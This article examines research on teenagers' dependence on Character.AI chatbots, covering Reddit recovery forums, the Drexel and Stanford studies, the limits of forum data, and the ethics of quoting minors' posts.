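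Most replies to teenagers' posts offered information or emotional support, though some dismissed or mocked the writer. Posts about withdrawal or excessive use tended to draw advice and practical strategies, while posts about relapse more often drew reassurance and encouragement.

This seems humane, since someone who has just relapsed probably feels bad enough already. But someone who has relapsed several times needs not only reassurance but also advice on what to do differently.

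The replies sound kinder than those Nathan remembers from 2023. The forum may have changed, but he and the researchers also looked at different kinds of posts. He read announcements by people who had deleted their accounts, which fans of an app may take as criticism of it. The researchers chose posts in which teenagers admitted to a problem.

Commenters also argued about who was to blame. In a companion paper, *Who is Responsible for Teens’ AI Companion Overreliance?*, Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues (2026) found that those who raised the question often blamed parents and the platform rather than the teenagers. These commenters saw parents as gatekeepers and criticised the company's design choices, but disagreed about whether restrictions would take too much freedom from teenagers. Blaming the company may spare a young user some shame, but it does little to help them stay off the app.

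### Whether peer support works

There are reasons to expect the forums to help some users. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that people who have suffered a serious loss develop empathy for themselves by identifying with others who have had similar losses. The American Psychiatric Association's *What Is Technology Addiction* says support groups, including twelve-step groups, help many people recovering from technology addictions, and lists anonymity and easy access as advantages of online groups. It also recommends addressing any other mental health problems, which matters here because so many of the teenagers started using the app to cope with distress.

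The forums also carry risks. Their members are not clinicians, and someone who posts about quitting a chatbot may have severe depression, in which case strangers' tips could delay treatment. Minors and adults take part under pseudonyms. In mid-2025 the founder of r/Character_AI_Recovery was 18 and still trying to quit. That gives the forum credibility with its members, but running it is a heavy responsibility for someone that age.

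A user can also leave Character.AI and take the habit to another chatbot. The few teenagers on r/CharacterAI who mentioned trying similar sites were usually dissatisfied with updates, not trying to quit. A user who counts days away from only one app would record a switch to another as success. Recovery forums that cover chatbots in general have an advantage here, because a member who switches chatbots has not met the group's aim.

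The recovery forum is on Reddit, which some people also find hard to leave. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous names Reddit among the platforms that people use compulsively, and the teenager who feared remembering only AI chats also mentioned scrolling it. For most members, a few minutes in a check-in thread is surely better than a night of chatting with bots, but someone who refreshes the forum all evening for replies has gained less.

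There is little evidence on whether members stay off chatbots. The fellowship supports its method by citing a review by Stanford researchers, which found that AA was nearly always more effective than other therapies at producing continuous abstinence from alcohol. Shen and colleagues cite research in which anonymous peer support helped people with substance addictions. Neither result necessarily applies to chatbots, because an alcoholic can aim never to drink again, but teenagers will encounter chatbots at school, in search engines and on their phones.

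The UBC figures reflect only what people thought had helped them when they posted. A post written in the second week after quitting counts as a success even if the writer reinstalls the app in the third, and David's one or two clean weeks show how easily that could happen. People who quit and lost interest may never post again, which would bias the figures the other way. To find out whether the forums work, researchers would have to follow new members and similar non-members for several months and record their use of every chatbot.

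## What forum posts can show about dependence

Reporters, campaigners and researchers all use the forums as evidence, but they need different things from them. Reporters mostly need people to interview. 404 Media and WORLD built their stories about quitting around members of recovery forums, who could answer follow-up questions. The evidence is weaker when reporters quote post titles or describe a run of complaints. The titles voted to the top of r/CharacterAI show what active members cared about that week.

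Campaigners and litigants have to show what the company did. The Consumer Federation of America complained about emails sent in characters' names, and the emails themselves are the best proof. A post by someone who kept getting them while trying to quit describes their effect, but its anonymous author is hard to question. Families who sue are in a stronger position because they can name the user and ask for that user's chats.

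### The largest study of teenagers' posts

For their September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 subreddits about AI. A keyword filter scored each post, giving extra points when, for example, words about attachment appeared alongside words about distress. That left 9,884 posts. GPT-4o mini classified 6,511 of these as likely to come from teenagers, and the researchers then removed duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones, leaving 5,608.

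The same model then picked out passages about dependence, distress and related problems. The researchers kept a passage only if it matched the original post word for word, which excluded any quotations the model had invented. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. r/CharacterAI supplied 2,254 of the posts, or 57 per cent. None of the 59 subreddits quoted is a recovery forum, so the study leaves out the places where people write about quitting day by day.

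Software grouped quotations with similar meanings into 62 topics, leaving out the 38 per cent that did not clearly fit any. Two of the researchers then reviewed the topics together, dropped or merged some, and arranged the remaining 53 in seven groups. Because they worked together, there is no measure of how far two people working separately would have agreed. The number of topics also depends on the software's settings, and ranged from 41 to 77 across ten high-scoring settings before any human review.

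| What the posts describe | Posts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork and loss of control | 1,730 | 3,068 |
| AI as a source of support that is always available | 1,553 | 2,561 |
| Effects of dependence on relationships, well-being and sense of reality | 844 | 1,154 |
| Characters drifting into romantic, sexual or stereotyped roles | 801 | 1,083 |
| Effects of role-play on identity, memory and emotions | 664 | 929 |
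| Updates, subscriptions, filters and data practices | 584 | 816 |
| Teenagers' particular vulnerability, and reactions to age limits | 401 | 667 |

A post can count in several groups, and the counts do not show what share of teenage users belongs to each group. The first group is large partly because the keyword filter and the instructions for choosing quotations both favoured signs of dependence.

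The main finding is that users can feel guilt or grief over a character even when they know it is artificial. Some felt guilty towards the character, and others towards themselves. One user felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. Another did well in several hard classes, so their grades would not have shown a problem, but they took no pleasure in their success because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

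Users often grieved after an update. One described a character as dead because a new model had changed its personality, although the company had not deleted the character. Another wanted the old character back, with its wording, emojis and excited punctuation. One user had a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

Because users were attached, the companies' decisions also affected them financially. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Some copied old conversations into another account to protect themselves, and one used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform while waiting for access to return.

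Namvarpour and colleagues explain these reactions by "perceived reciprocity", the sense that a relationship goes both ways. They trace it to replies that fit the moment, memory of a shared past, and a personality consistent enough to seem like a person's. They offer this as a way to study attachment and do not claim that reciprocity alone causes dependence. Researchers could test part of the idea by giving randomly chosen users a character with a weaker memory and checking whether they become less attached than other users.

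### What "teen-relevant" means

Namvarpour and colleagues call the posts "teen-relevant" because they could not verify anyone's age. The model accepted a post if the writer gave an age from 13 to 17 or if there were enough indirect clues, such as homework, teachers and parents' rules. It might therefore accept posts by a 19-year-old living at home or an adult pretending to be younger, and it would probably miss a 16-year-old who wrote only about a favourite character.

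On 1,000 test posts, the model had a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.740. About 95 of every 100 posts it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and it found 74 of every 100 teenage posts. Without verified ages, correctness can only be judged from the text. The posts it missed may also differ from those it found, since teenagers who never mention school or parents could have quite different problems.

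The test posts also seem to have been a different mix from those in the study. The published accuracy figures imply that about 31 per cent of the test posts were by teenagers and that the model flagged about 24 per cent. In the study, it flagged 66 per cent of the candidates. Perhaps teenagers wrote far more of those posts, in which case the model's precision may have been even higher than in the test. But if the model was more likely to flag posts about loneliness and attachment, whoever wrote them, its precision would have been lower.

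### What a post can establish

One honest post is enough to show that an experience occurs. Thousands of people describe similar guilt, distress and failed attempts to stop, and it is very unlikely that they are all joking or lying. The posts also describe what the experience is like, in details that few questionnaires would cover, such as a change in a character's punctuation.

Forum data has advantages over interviews and surveys. In their study of 318 posts on r/CharacterAI, Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people post anonymously and when they choose. Posters therefore have less reason to give a respectable answer and less time to forget. Shen and colleagues add that chatbot addiction is fairly rare and that forums are a good place to find varied cases. The argument about memory is strongest for a plea for help written during a bad week, but a teenager who posts about a whole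 summer of chatting relies on memory much as an interviewee does.

Forum posts are subject to selection bias, which arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the group of interest. People who post about dependence have recognised a problem, want to discuss it and use Reddit. Users who are equally dependent but see nothing wrong may never post, and the same is true of users who got bored and left. Collecting more posts from the same forum would not remove this bias.

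Forum posts cannot establish what caused the problems users describe. A user can report that their grades fell after they installed the app, but not what their grades would have been without it. If they became depressed at the same time, they may not know whether the app or the depression lowered their grades.

### Two misleading percentages

The 318 posts came from 291 accounts, equivalent to about 0.01 per cent of r/CharacterAI's roughly 2.5 million members. That percentage does not show how common dependence is, because the 291 accounts cover only apparent teenagers whose posts the search found, while the membership figure includes adults and inactive accounts. Some of the 291 users may also not have been dependent, such as the teenager who asked whether heavy use was bad if it brought joy.

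Estimating how common dependence is among the forum's teenage users requires knowing how many there are and how likely a dependent teenager is to write a post that the search would find. Suppose, for illustration, that the forum had 500,000 teenage users and that all 291 accounts belonged to dependent teenagers. If 1 in 100 dependent teenagers wrote such a post, about 29,100 would be dependent, or 5.8 per cent. If 1 in 10 did, the figure would be about 0.6 per cent, and the posts provide no way to tell which estimate is correct.

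Percentages within the samples can also mislead, because they may have different denominators. Relapse appears in 15 of the 318 posts by teenagers on Character.AI, or 4.7 per cent. For chatbot users in general, Shen and colleagues report a figure almost five times as high, 22.8 per cent, but it is based only on the 197 entries that mention any symptom. The 45 entries that mention relapse make up 13.5 per cent of all 334 entries in their sample.

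Some of the remaining gap comes from how the samples were selected. Everyone in Shen and colleagues' sample reported being addicted, whereas the teenagers' sample includes people who lost interest in the app.

The two teams also define relapse differently. Namvarpour and colleagues count it only when a user quits and then returns. Shen and colleagues define it as being unable to cut down voluntarily. Namvarpour's team mostly codes that as conflict, in 60 posts about frustration at not being able to stop. Adding those to its 15 relapse posts would give between 60 and 75 posts, depending on overlap, or 19 to 24 per cent of its sample. The definitions match only roughly, but this would put the team's relapse rate above Shen's 13.5 per cent instead of below it. The two studies therefore don't show which group relapses more.

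### Evidence from outside the forums

Surveys can reach people who never post. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). The team recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The team paid 237 of them an extra $20 each to donate chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

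The donated chats are a useful check on what people say about themselves. Only 11.8 per cent of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who shared chats, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that the researchers' method classed as companionship. This figure probably overstates real attachment, since a romantic scene in a story can count.

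Participants rated their well-being on six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. After adjusting for factors such as age and intensity of use, those who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored lower than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). In the same analysis, more intense use was associated with higher well-being. The intensity scale measures emotional connection and daily habit as well as time, but this result still counts against treating heavy use as a problem in itself.

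The positive link between intensity of use and well-being disappeared for people who came mainly for companionship. Among these users, those who confided more in the chatbot tended to have lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues state that a survey taken at one time can't show cause. Unhappy people may seek out chatbots, or chatbots may make them unhappier. The publicity was less careful. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), includes "may". But Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, told Stanford (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which describes a change that a single survey could not measure.

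A follow-up survey comes closer to observing change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those reached again (108) had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using it, but coming for companionship made no clear difference. Forum posts alone give little idea of how many users simply stop.

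Users who kept up more intense or personal use tended to spend less time with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The effects were small. The same survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being, so the order of events is uncertain. For example, someone might turn to a chatbot after their friends move away.

Nearly 63 per cent of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, and the most intense users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically but accept that they could not remove all the bias. A survey may therefore lose some of the kind of heavy users who post on the forums.

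Neither Stanford study covers minors or measures addiction. A user can have low well-being and still be able to stop, so the results don't give a rate of dependence. Zhang and colleagues also cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Those figures measure use and don't show how many teenagers have problems with it.

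An experiment can test cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference was still there two weeks after participants resumed using AI. The longer break also led participants to see more people in person. But 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result may not apply to people attached to a character.

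A similar trial with Character.AI users could test impaired control directly by recording who was unable to stay away. It would need care, since some of these users rely on the app to cope with distress and a sudden break could harm them.

### Using minors' posts

The teenagers who asked r/CharacterAI for help were writing to other users, not to researchers or reporters. The ethics board that reviewed the Drexel studies decided they were not human-subjects research, which normally requires consent or a formal reason to waive it. For the September 2026 study, the reasons were that the posts were public and the researchers had no contact with the writers. Shen and colleagues used similar material, but their university's ethics board approved the protocol as research. The Stanford team studied adults who had signed up, and it obtained their consent.

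Reusing the posts could still do harm, despite the Drexel decision. Namvarpour and colleagues treat them as sensitive because they may contain minors' disclosures about mental health and sexuality. They leave out usernames and links, and paraphrase every quotation so that nobody can find the post by searching for its wording. Paraphrasing is the right choice when the writer may be 14, although it prevents readers from checking the original words, which matter in a study about how people describe their feelings.

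When the press quotes a post or its title word for word, anyone can search for the quote and may find everything else the account has posted. A teenager whose title is quoted may not know about the article, and deleting the post may not help, since public archives keep copies and researchers collect data from them. Interviews are easier to defend because the person has agreed to talk and a reporter can change names, as WORLD did for the pupil it calls Ava.

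Asking every writer for consent could also do harm. Researchers would have to contact minors about something many of them hide, and might need permission from parents who don't know about it.

Paraphrasing posts in a published study doesn't protect their writers' privacy during the analysis. The Drexel researchers used OpenAI's models to sort the posts, which gave another company text that may include minors' accounts of distress. The Stanford team first summarised its donated chats with a model on its own machines, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the summaries. Researchers who study teenagers' posts could at least do the same, or do all the sorting on their own machines.
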